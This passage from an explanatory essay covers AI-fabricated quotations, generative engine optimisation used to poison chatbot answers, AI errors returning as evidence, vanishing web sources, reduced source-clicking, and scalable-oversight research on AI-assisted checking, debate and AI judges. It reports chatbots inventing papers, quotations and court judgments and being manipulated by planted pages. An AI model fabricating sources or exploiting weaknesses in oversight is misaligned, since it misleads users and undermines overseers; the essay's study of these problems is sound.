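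Quotations from Nicolaou in *Forbes*, *Glamour* and *Vice* are independent evidence only if each outlet established who she was. A reporter who finds them may reasonably take them as a sign that somebody has checked, but if the outlets all relied on the same profile, the later quotations add no evidence. A phone call would then help more than another search. Journalists seem to be learning this. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) reports that reporters and publicists changed their habits after Press Gazette exposed "Barbara Santini", one of Britain's most quoted psychologists, as an invention.

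In September 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reported that the technology site WinBuzzer had quoted EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, from an article she never wrote. The same journalist used the quotation again in July and August. He told EFF that it "must be a case of AI slop" and that he used AI tools for research and citations. Anyone who compared the three stories would have found them in agreement, even though the same journalist wrote them all.

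In June 2026 EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted several nonexistent EFF employees in two months. After EFF tried to contact it, the site published a story quoting a nonexistent executive director. EFF did not establish whether AI or a person made up the names. An organisation can check its own staff list, so it is easier to disprove that these employees exist than that a freelance therapist in Cyprus does.

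### Pages written for answer engines

The second route does not involve a journalist. Companies have long written pages to rank well in search results. With generative engine optimisation, they write pages for AI answer engines to pick up and repeat. Much of this is ordinary marketing, but The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes a dishonest example, in which chatbots in China recommended the "Apollo 9", a wristband that doesn't exist. Some users still got the recommendation a day after the state broadcaster had exposed it, although most chatbots soon corrected their answers.

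In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort it takes to manipulate AI answers, after Lily Ray, a search specialist, told him the practice was widespread. He describes the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets few visitors, he published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It reported a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked him first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Germain wrote in his BBC article that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

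Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then published a rival page that ranked her first, but it didn't work. Germain thinks his lead was too strong by then, because that article and several blog posts had mentioned his ranking. If he is right, the engine counted those pages as support for his ranking, even though they all derived from one joke and at least one of them debunked it.

Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. In its defence, Google similarly said that its results can suffer where there is a "data void", where little has been published on a subject, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews appearing in such cases. This defence is fair for most searches, but it is less reassuring for historians and fact-checkers, who spend much of their time on questions that few people have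 written about. Commercial searches are also vulnerable. Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which about 44 percent of the time ChatGPT cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first.

Checking whether the cited page supports the answer would not reveal the problem, because Germain's page fully supported it. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording separately whether a source has a tie to its subject, whether the answer adopts the source's claim, whether the tie matters, and whether the answer discloses it. If evidence on any of these is missing, the verdict stays "unresolved", so a failure to find a tie never counts as proof of independence. That is a sensible rule for people too. Zhou and colleagues have tested their software only on made-up records, so it isn't yet known how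 well anyone could apply the scheme to real pages.

### From one AI's error to another AI's evidence

In a few recorded cases, an AI made an error, somebody published it, and an AI then cited the published version as evidence.

The clearest case dates from 2023. Daniel Griffin, a researcher who studies web search, asked two chatbots about a 1948 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon that doesn't exist. Both described it anyway, and he posted their replies online as examples of chatbot errors. Microsoft's Bing then found his post and presented the paper as real. Sims notes in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* that disclaimers did not prevent this. The error certainly came from AI, because Griffin had prompted the chatbots himself.

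Ray describes a more typical case in *The AI Slop Loop*. When she asked Perplexity for news about her field, the answer included Google's "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", which never happened. Perplexity cited posts on two marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray judged that both posts were AI-written. She thinks the update was made up in one AI-generated article, which automated sites then copied. That is plausible, but she calls it a working theory, and nobody has found the first article. She wrote in 2026 that chatbots still described the update confidently, although one of them, when pressed, seemed to have information that the update wasn't real.

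In January 2026 Ray deliberately published an AI-generated article about another fake update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim and linked the pizza to a real episode from 2024. ChatGPT also repeated it but warned that it did not match Google's official announcements. That spring, Ray saw a paid version of ChatGPT limit its searches on a similar question to the websites of two specialists she trusts, so this kind of error may already be less common in the better models.

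Grokipedia creates loops on a larger scale, though many of its errors began with people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that the *Guardian* put just over a dozen questions to ChatGPT, which cited Grokipedia nine times. One answer repeated discredited claims about Richard Evans, the historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Evans had already found that Grokipedia's entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, repeated Speer's own lies, which a 2017 biography had corrected, Dezső recounts in *Elon Musk’s latest move*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*.

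Nine citations in a dozen questions is an unusually high rate. The search company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in about 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 2 percent, according to a *Verge* article quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. But Grokipedia's errors may last, because it stopped processing suggested corrections in April 2026, Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote that August, citing an investigation by Lawfare. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still credits it with finding obscure details that Wikipedia lacks. These could be useful leads for someone prepared to look for the original source.

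Other well-known cases are only partial loops, because a person made up the original falsehood. The researcher Almira Osmanović Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted two fake preprints about it. According to the newsletter AI Central, four chatbots came to present the condition as real, and a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints before the journal retracted the paper. Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers, that checking someone's source used to mean going back a step or two and would now take far longer. An AI Overview also presented as fact a disease that a blogger made up in 2017, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made up disease as medical fact*.

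In China, DeepSeek's chatbot wrote an apology from the company to the actor Wang Yibo that included a fictitious court judgment, and news outlets reported it as real. The summaries in OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025) say that AI systems then picked up the reports, but the summaries are weak evidence of that because AI wrote them. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek becomes subject and source of market misinformation* (2025) describes false rumours of business deals that passed from the web to DeepSeek's chatbot and back. When Caixin's reporters asked about the deals, the chatbot mostly told them to consult official announcements.

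All these loops run through search, so an error can return as evidence within a day, and a correction can stop it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, raises the possibility of a slower loop, in which published AI errors enter the training data of later models. A model that learned an error this way could repeat it without citing anything, which would make the loop much harder to document. The fifth premise is true in that AI errors do return as evidence, but nobody has measured how often.

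### Originals that disappear

Tracing also fails when the original is gone. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, sampled almost a million web pages saved between 2013 and 2023 and found that a quarter no longer worked in October 2023. Among pages from 2013, 38 percent had disappeared, and even among those from 2023, 8 percent had.

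Pew also tested the links on existing pages. About 23 percent of news pages and 21 percent of government pages had at least one dead link. On Wikipedia, 54 percent of articles had a dead link among their references, and 11 percent of all references that linked to other sites were dead. These figures probably understate the loss, because Pew counted a page as gone only when its address stopped working, and a page that still opens may no longer contain the cited sentence.

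Answer engines can't have caused much of this. Pew finished its checks in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release and before Google had introduced AI Overviews to the general public. Pages vanish because companies close, publishers redesign their sites and stop paying for old ones, and people delete things they regret. Deleting a page can also be the responsible choice. Ray took down her pizza article when she saw other sites spreading it, but anyone who finds a copy now can't trace it to the original page.

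The usual remedy for a missing page is the Wayback Machine, where the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps dated copies of web pages. In July 2025, the site WebProNews published an article quoting EFF's cybersecurity director, Eva Galperin, who had never spoken to the site. The article later disappeared from WebProNews, and EFF relied on the Archive's copy to show what the site had published.

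Some publishers now restrict the Internet Archive's copying of their sites because they fear that AI companies will take articles from the Archive when they can't take them from a newspaper's own site. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that the *New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawlers and that the *Guardian* had limited access to its articles. It counted 241 news sites that barred at least one of the Archive's crawlers, most of them owned by USA Today Co. The publishers' fear has some basis. The Archive's Wayback Machine was among the 200 most heavily used of some 15 million web domains in a Google dataset for training language models, and in 2023 the Archive briefly went offline after somebody using Amazon's servers requested tens of thousands of its files per second.

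Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied on Techdirt that the concerns were understandable but unfounded, because the Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for scraping. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, warned that the public would have less access to the historical record. Publishers and the Archive may both be right about what they stand to lose. The Archive's limits probably stop bulk copying better than they did in 2023, but a publisher can't confirm that and would be harmed if they failed. When a publisher blocks the Archive, the harm falls on readers and researchers, usually years later.

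Publishers keep archives but can change them, so these archives are not independent records of what was first published. Libraries hold printed newspapers and some collections of web pages. The invented Poilievre quotation is still on page A7 of the printed *New York Times*, but a story that appeared only online may have no copy outside the publisher's archive.

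## Whether readers open the sources

The argument's sixth premise is that readers rarely open the sources, so few people outside these professions can notice errors. This affects professional work because readers sometimes catch errors that editors miss, as the reader who queried the Poilievre quotation did, and because their visits help pay for original reporting through advertising and subscriptions.

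### Clicks on pages with AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which produced an AI summary, and 18 percent did.

| What users did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
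| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These differences don't prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. Only 8 percent of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53 percent of those with ten or more words and 60 percent of those that began with a question word. Someone who types a bank's name wants its website and will probably click through to it whatever else is on the page. But a search for how many ounces are in a pound can be answered without a click, and Google was displaying such answers above its results long before it had AI summaries.

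*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same records with a model that adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. For the simplest queries, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when a summary appeared ($e^{-0.68} \approx 0.51$). The gap was smaller for longer queries. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim, because two queries with the same length and grammar can have very different purposes.

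### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the cause directly. In January 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension on their computers that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 396 of them to use Google as normal and 374 to use a version in which the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. In each group, more than 95 percent of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

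Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they could see it, a drop of 38 percent. The share of searches with no such clicks rose from 54 to 72 percent. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80 percent of them.

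A revised analysis puts the drop at 39.8 percent. In a ProMarket article about it, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside overviews got only about 8 percent of all clicks. People who clicked stayed on the sites about as long in both groups, which seems to contradict Google's claim that overviews send publishers better-quality visits.

Pew probably underestimated how often people click. In the experiment, people who could see an overview clicked to at least one outside site in 28 percent of searches, about three times Pew's figure. Pew counted a click only if the next page visited matched a link it found when it repeated the search weeks later, so it would have missed clicks on results that had since changed. The experiment also included only active desktop users. But the two studies found fairly similar relative drops in clicks.

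Most of the lost clicks were probably not attempts to verify anything, since people also click on search results to shop, read and find opening hours. The two groups were equally satisfied with the information they found, but that is weak evidence about accuracy, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to be dissatisfied.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, before and after Google introduced overviews in the United States. As Agarwal and Sen point out, this method can't rule out other changes that affected English-language readers at the same time. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan contrast their results with a study in which Reddit gained engagement, perhaps because overviews often cite Reddit although it seldom ranks near the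 top of ordinary results.

### Publishers' losses

Traffic from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 percent worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States. The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* takes these figures, measured by the analytics company Chartbeat, from a Reuters Institute report.

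AI Overviews probably caused only part of that. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, they reduced clicks from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or about 19 percent, counting searches without an overview. Google had introduced overviews before November 2024, so only their spread after that date could have contributed to the drop. But the experiment covered websites of every kind, and news sites may have lost more than most. Ammon News' *Publishers fear AI search summaries and chatbots mean ‘end of traffic era’* also mentions chatbots and changes to search algorithms as causes.

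Publishers' own statements are harder to assess. According to the EBU, the *Financial Times* has said its search traffic fell by 25 to 30 percent. UCLA Anderson Review reports that *Business Insider* cut 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, but that period began two years before Google introduced overviews to the general public. The 280 media leaders in another Reuters Institute survey forecast a 43 percent fall in search traffic over three years.

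Staff cuts on that scale would leave fewer people to check stories before publication. Lost visits, though, seem to explain little of independent fact-checkers' financial trouble.

### What people say they do

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Only 1 percent of people called chatbots their main source of news.

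News outlets have reported two very different figures from this survey for how often people open the sources. In GIJN's quotation from the report, 42 percent of chatbot users "always or often" click through to the original news. The marketing news site PPC Land and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* both give 4 percent. The two percentages are most likely shares of different groups, since 42 percent of the 10 percent who use chatbots for news is about 4 percent of everyone. If so, it is misleading to compare that 4 percent with the 19 percent who, according to PPC Land, click through from search results. Much of the gap would exist because more people use search engines than chatbots.

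People probably also overstate how much they check. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. Looking up more information online and reviewing the sources the AI gave were among the most common methods. In a separate interview, one user admitted she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush.

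Researchers see much less checking when they watch people. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10 percent. Even that count is generous, because it includes hovering the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Yet 42 percent of those who saw citations checked at least once, so a person could truthfully say they sometimes verify answers while leaving nearly all of them unchecked. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, also found little checking when 12 students used nine AI systems. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at about 12 percent, but 12 people are too few to say much about differences between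 systems.

### Trust and blame

In BBC audience research cited in the foreword to the EBU's study of AI answers, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. People in some countries may be a little more suspicious of AI answers about news than about other subjects, but The Decoder reports that 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news trust what they get.

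The BBC also asked people how they would react to errors in an AI summary of the news, and 42 percent said they would trust the original news source less. *AI Grows Up*, an article by Ipsos, the polling company that did the research, says people blamed the government, regulators and news organisations as well as AI companies. Opening the source would often show that the news organisation had reported the story correctly, but a reader who stops at the summary can't find that out, so the newsroom may lose trust over the AI's error.

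These were answers to a hypothetical question, and the BBC has a stake in the results. How people react to a real error may depend on whether they notice it. In an experiment with 5,151 Americans, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each person one chatbot answer, either right or wrong. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day, and another recommended five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug. On average, people rated the accuracy of the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 and the wrong ones 3.63.

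### Whether irrelevant citations raise trust

If people seldom open citations, an answer could gain credibility from links that don't support it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 Americans, who read search answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. References raised their trust in the AI's answers, and broken or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer.

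Ding and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They showed some participants citations taken at random from answers to other people's questions. Citations raised trust overall, but random ones raised it less than relevant ones, and five raised it no more than one. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, which suggests that a glance at an irrelevant web address can be enough to remove the undeserved trust. But this comparison involved fewer than 200 answers, and the people who checked may have been more suspicious from the start.

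The two experiments may have had different results because a random link is easier to recognise as wrong than an invented reference. A link to a recipe under an answer about the Moon looks odd at once, while an invented reference usually has a plausible title. For the same reason, the unrelated biography of Voltaire in the earlier example would be hard to spot unless the reader opened it.

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of which AI answers users prefer, is consistent with Li and Aral. It found that irrelevant citations made users favour an answer about as much as supporting citations did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradictory citations had no significant effect.

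Experts may judge citations more critically. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers made between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations overall. In a smaller set of 169 choices, experts also marked answers down when the numbered citations did not match the reference list, a formatting error that readers can spot without opening the sources.

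Warren, Eser and colleagues found that adding source icons to an answer had little effect on trust in either direction and did not raise it significantly. However, their participants saw only a screenshot, so the icons may have been easier to ignore than working links. Together, these studies suggest that citations can raise trust modestly even when nobody opens them, but that the effect depends on the subject, the reader and the design of the page.

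### Did readers ever check?

One objection is that hardly anyone followed footnotes or links before AI, so little checking has been lost. Pew's figures partly support this, since people clicked a result on only 15 percent of visits to search pages without an AI summary. Even if the true share is nearer the 50 percent in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people ended many searches without opening a source.

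Opening a search result is different from following a footnote, though. A reader who follows a footnote has seen the claim and decided to check it, whereas people often had to open a search result just to get the answer. Someone who wanted to know when Bob Marley's home became a museum might have opened a newspaper report and seen its date and the paper's name at the top, without intending to verify anything. With an AI summary, that person can get the answer without opening the report. The objection is probably right about deliberate checking, which was always rare, but it overlooks the sources that people used to see by accident.

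A stronger reply to the premise is that a few careful readers can be enough. If each of $n$ readers has a chance $c$ of spotting and reporting a false quotation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - c)^n$$

Suppose one reader in a thousand would check an article's sources and catch an error. If the article had 10,000 readers, someone would almost certainly catch it, and the chance would still be 99.8 percent if the article lost 38 percent of those readers. For an article with 500 readers, the same loss would reduce the chance from 39 to 27 percent. Falling traffic would therefore do the most harm to checks on local news, specialist sites and other work with small audiences. The harm would be smaller if the readers who stopped visiting were mostly people who would never have checked.

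This protection depends on many people reading the same text. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, so $n$ is 1 and the chance of catching the error is the chance that this person checks. Google may show similar overviews to many people, but Pew notes that the summary for a given search can change over time. A reader who reports a false quotation in an article can get it corrected for later readers, but someone who finds one in a private chatbot answer may have no way to warn the next person who asks.

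## Whether human checking can keep pace with AI

AI developers also rely on people's judgments of a model's work, both to train the model and to decide whether it is safe to release. But a model can write far more than people have time to read, and they may not understand all of it. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that help people judge such work.

The term covers both the quantity and the difficulty of the work to be checked. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" instead for work that exceeds human ability. Historians, journalists and fact-checkers have experience mostly with quantity. The AI output they check is plentiful, fluent and mostly right, and people who supervise more capable systems will probably face the same combination. Output that is mostly right makes checkers less careful. An editor who has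 looked up 50 quotations and found nothing wrong has little reason to look up the next one, much as volunteers in the simulated flight came to rely on an aid that was usually right.

### What different checks cost

Some checks on a quotation take a moment, while others may never end. The table lists four, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What software can do | What it leaves to a person |
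|---|---|---|
| Do the words match a source the checker holds? | Compare the texts almost instantly and show any difference | Getting the right source, confirming who spoke, deciding whether a change matters |
| Does the source support the claim? | Give a verdict and point to a passage | Reading the passage, at least when the claim is doubtful or important |
| Does the context change the meaning? | Fetch surrounding pages and related documents | Knowing what kind of document it is and why somebody wrote it |
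| Is there no such record anywhere? | Search everything in digital form | Searching the rest, and deciding when to stop |

Most of the work in checking the exact words of a quotation is getting the source. Once the checker has it, ordinary software can search it for the quoted words, ignoring line breaks and punctuation, and show the nearest passage if they are missing. This doesn't work if the only source is another program's transcript of a speech, or if the speaker used a different language from the quotation.

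Judging whether a source supports a claim requires understanding both, so software that does this has to be an AI model, which also makes mistakes. Even at the 2 percent error rate that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in their AI judge, about 2,000 verdicts across their whole audit would be wrong.

Checking the context of a statement or confirming that a source does not exist is harder to automate because the evidence is often outside the text. Comparing wording would not reveal that Setsuko S. wrote her patriotic sentence for a teacher, or that nobody ever wrote Mary Ellis's letter. A chatbot can invent a letter in a second, and an archivist may then spend an afternoon looking for it. Faster AI widens that gap unless searching also takes less time.

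### How far spot checks go

An editor who can't check everything can check a random sample. Rosenbaum's book has a little over 400 citations, and 26 of its quotations failed scrutiny. Suppose there were exactly 400 quotations, each with its own citation. The chance that a random check of $n$ of them would include none of the bad ones is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{26}{400}\right)^n$$

Checking 20 would miss all 26 about a quarter of the time, and checking 45 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time. At two minutes each, 45 checks take an hour and a half, which is a small amount of work to expect of a publisher.

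The 45 checks would turn up about three bad quotations on average and leave the other 23 in the book. A sample can reveal a problem, but removing all the bad quotations requires checking every quotation. The checker also has to look up the quoted words in the source. A careless checker who only confirmed that the cited books exist might recognise just half of the bad quotations in the sample, which would raise the chance of finding none from 5 to 23 percent.

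Sampling works less well as errors become rarer. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, a checker needs to examine about $3/r$ items, where $r$ is the error rate, or about 300 items if one in 100 is wrong and 3,000 if one in 1,000 is. If Rosenbaum's book had contained a single bad quotation, a checker would have had to examine 380 of its 400 quotations for the same chance of finding it.

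A publisher can tolerate a rare error that sampling misses, because one false quotation in a book usually leads to a correction and some embarrassment. Missed errors are a bigger worry for people supervising an AI agent that can change software or move money. One bad action in 10,000 could do serious damage, and a sample of a few hundred actions would almost certainly not include it.

### Checking claims with an AI's help

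If people can't read everything unaided, AI could help them read faster. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test with 80 crowdworkers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages.

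| Help given | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People took about one minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanations and two and a half with the passages, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same. But when an explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. Many said they found the explanations convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, even though the quotations or the reasoning could be wrong. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 percent of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

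That model is long out of date, and each group had only 16 people. Jain and colleagues ran a larger test with a better checker. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users and built an AI system that searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The system ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. When that share was 62 percent or less, people recruited online judged the sentence instead.

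| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people, unaided | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people judging doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence judging doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people judged the 280 doubtful sentences more accurately than the AI did, getting 71.3 percent right against its 60.5 percent. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of helping them. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly. With this help, people did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict led them to accept the AI's mistakes. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed had similarly said they wanted to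 see the evidence first.

The gain from 89.3 to 91.3 percent may be partly due to practice. The assisted judgments came later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task, and in a still later round the combined figure reached 90.3 percent with unaided people. By then the evidence no longer improved people's judgments, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgments worse. Warren and colleagues mention another study in which explanations from an automated detector helped laypeople recognise disinformation but did not help journalists. Professional checkers may therefore gain less accuracy from these tools than amateurs do, though the tools could still save them time.

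About three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person checked because the AI was fairly confident about them. Based on the published percentages, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged alone, while people who had the evidence were wrong on about 43 of the other 280. Sending people only the doubtful cases saves a great deal of work, but it doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes.

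Later studies on harder questions found smaller benefits. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed participants the AI's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, but the AI alone scored 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones.

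*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares a model called Sonnet with the most common answer among three unaided people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, and others were about whether an AI had lied or planned something unsafe. Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time and the people 62.5 percent. On 12.7 percent of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

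Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence scores and other settings to decide which of two sources to trust. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. People with AI assistance also made fewer useful corrections. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided people were right 36.7 percent of the time, but people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6 percent of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed because assisted people did better on questions that Sonnet got right, so a newsroom that measured only the average accuracy of its assisted checkers would miss this loss. These comparisons were not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of it.

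### Letting two AI systems argue

Evidence is less useful to a checker who can't interpret it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can pick the right side without being able to work out the answer alone. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

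In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared questioning one AI adviser with questioning two, using claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half of whom were sceptical. Each person judged a claim, questioned the adviser or advisers over three rounds, and judged the claim again.

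Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 sessions. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, because large shifts in both directions nearly cancelled out. When people began with a wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 percent changed their minds. When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent kept it. A single fluent adviser could apparently move people toward either a right or a wrong answer. Someone who asks one chatbot who wrote a sentence is in much the same position as those participants, except that a chatbot is normally meant to give the right answer.

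Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar study with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific subjects. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only encouraged early research. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in turns of at most 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy.

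Accuracy showed a statistically significant improvement after debate, but only to 57.6 percent. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the 95 percent confidence interval at about 48 to 68 percent. Each question had two possible answers, so by the end the group might have done no better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add people who saw the same kind of debate before a group discussion, which gives 61.3 percent. Among the quarter or so who were most confident afterwards, 75 percent were right.

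In both experiments, one of the two answers was always true, but checkers often have no such guarantee. However well two AI systems debated whether Voltaire wrote the famous sentence to Helvétius or to le Riche, a judge who had to choose between them would be wrong either way. Debate is also slow. Rahman and colleagues' tasks took about 11 minutes each, and at that rate Rosenbaum's 400 citations would take about 73 hours.

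Jain and colleagues found that, as a form of assistance, a one-round debate did significantly worse than showing people the evidence. So showing people the record looks like the better choice when a claim has one they can read. Debate may be more useful for questions that have no record, such as whether a research plan is sound.

### Using AI to check AI

All these methods need human time, which is limited, so developers also use AI models as judges. These judges make mistakes too. Webb responds that every measurement has some error, and that people can estimate it by checking a sample by hand. That is a good defence of using AI judges to estimate, for example, the share of claims that have support, because researchers can use the known error rates to correct the total, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular quotation is real.

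Debate does not reliably make AI judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that chance could explain. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that they instructed to imitate particular people. Those judges were 78.5 percent accurate after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the human participants.

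A second AI judge helps only to the extent that it fails on different questions. Researchers measure the overlap with a correlation, $\phi$, which is 0 if two judges' errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each judge is wrong a share $p$ of the time, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$$

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. With $p$ at 35 percent, close to the error rates in their study, these correlations give the following results.

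| Second judge | Both wrong | Share of the first judge's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first ($\phi = 0$) | 12% | 65% |
| People checking a model ($\phi = 0.41$) | 22% | 38% |
| Another model ($\phi = 0.60$) | 26% | 26% |

A second model would correct only about a quarter of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both learned from many of the same web pages.

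People do only slightly better than the second model, and the figures may overstate how often judges get the same questions wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets in which up to a tenth of the reference answers could be wrong, and when a reference answer is wrong, every judge who answers correctly counts as mistaken. They also chose questions that AI models found difficult, so the correlations could be quite different on easier ones.

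Adding more copies of one model doesn't solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from three to seven, accuracy did not change significantly. When these identical judges discussed their answers, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

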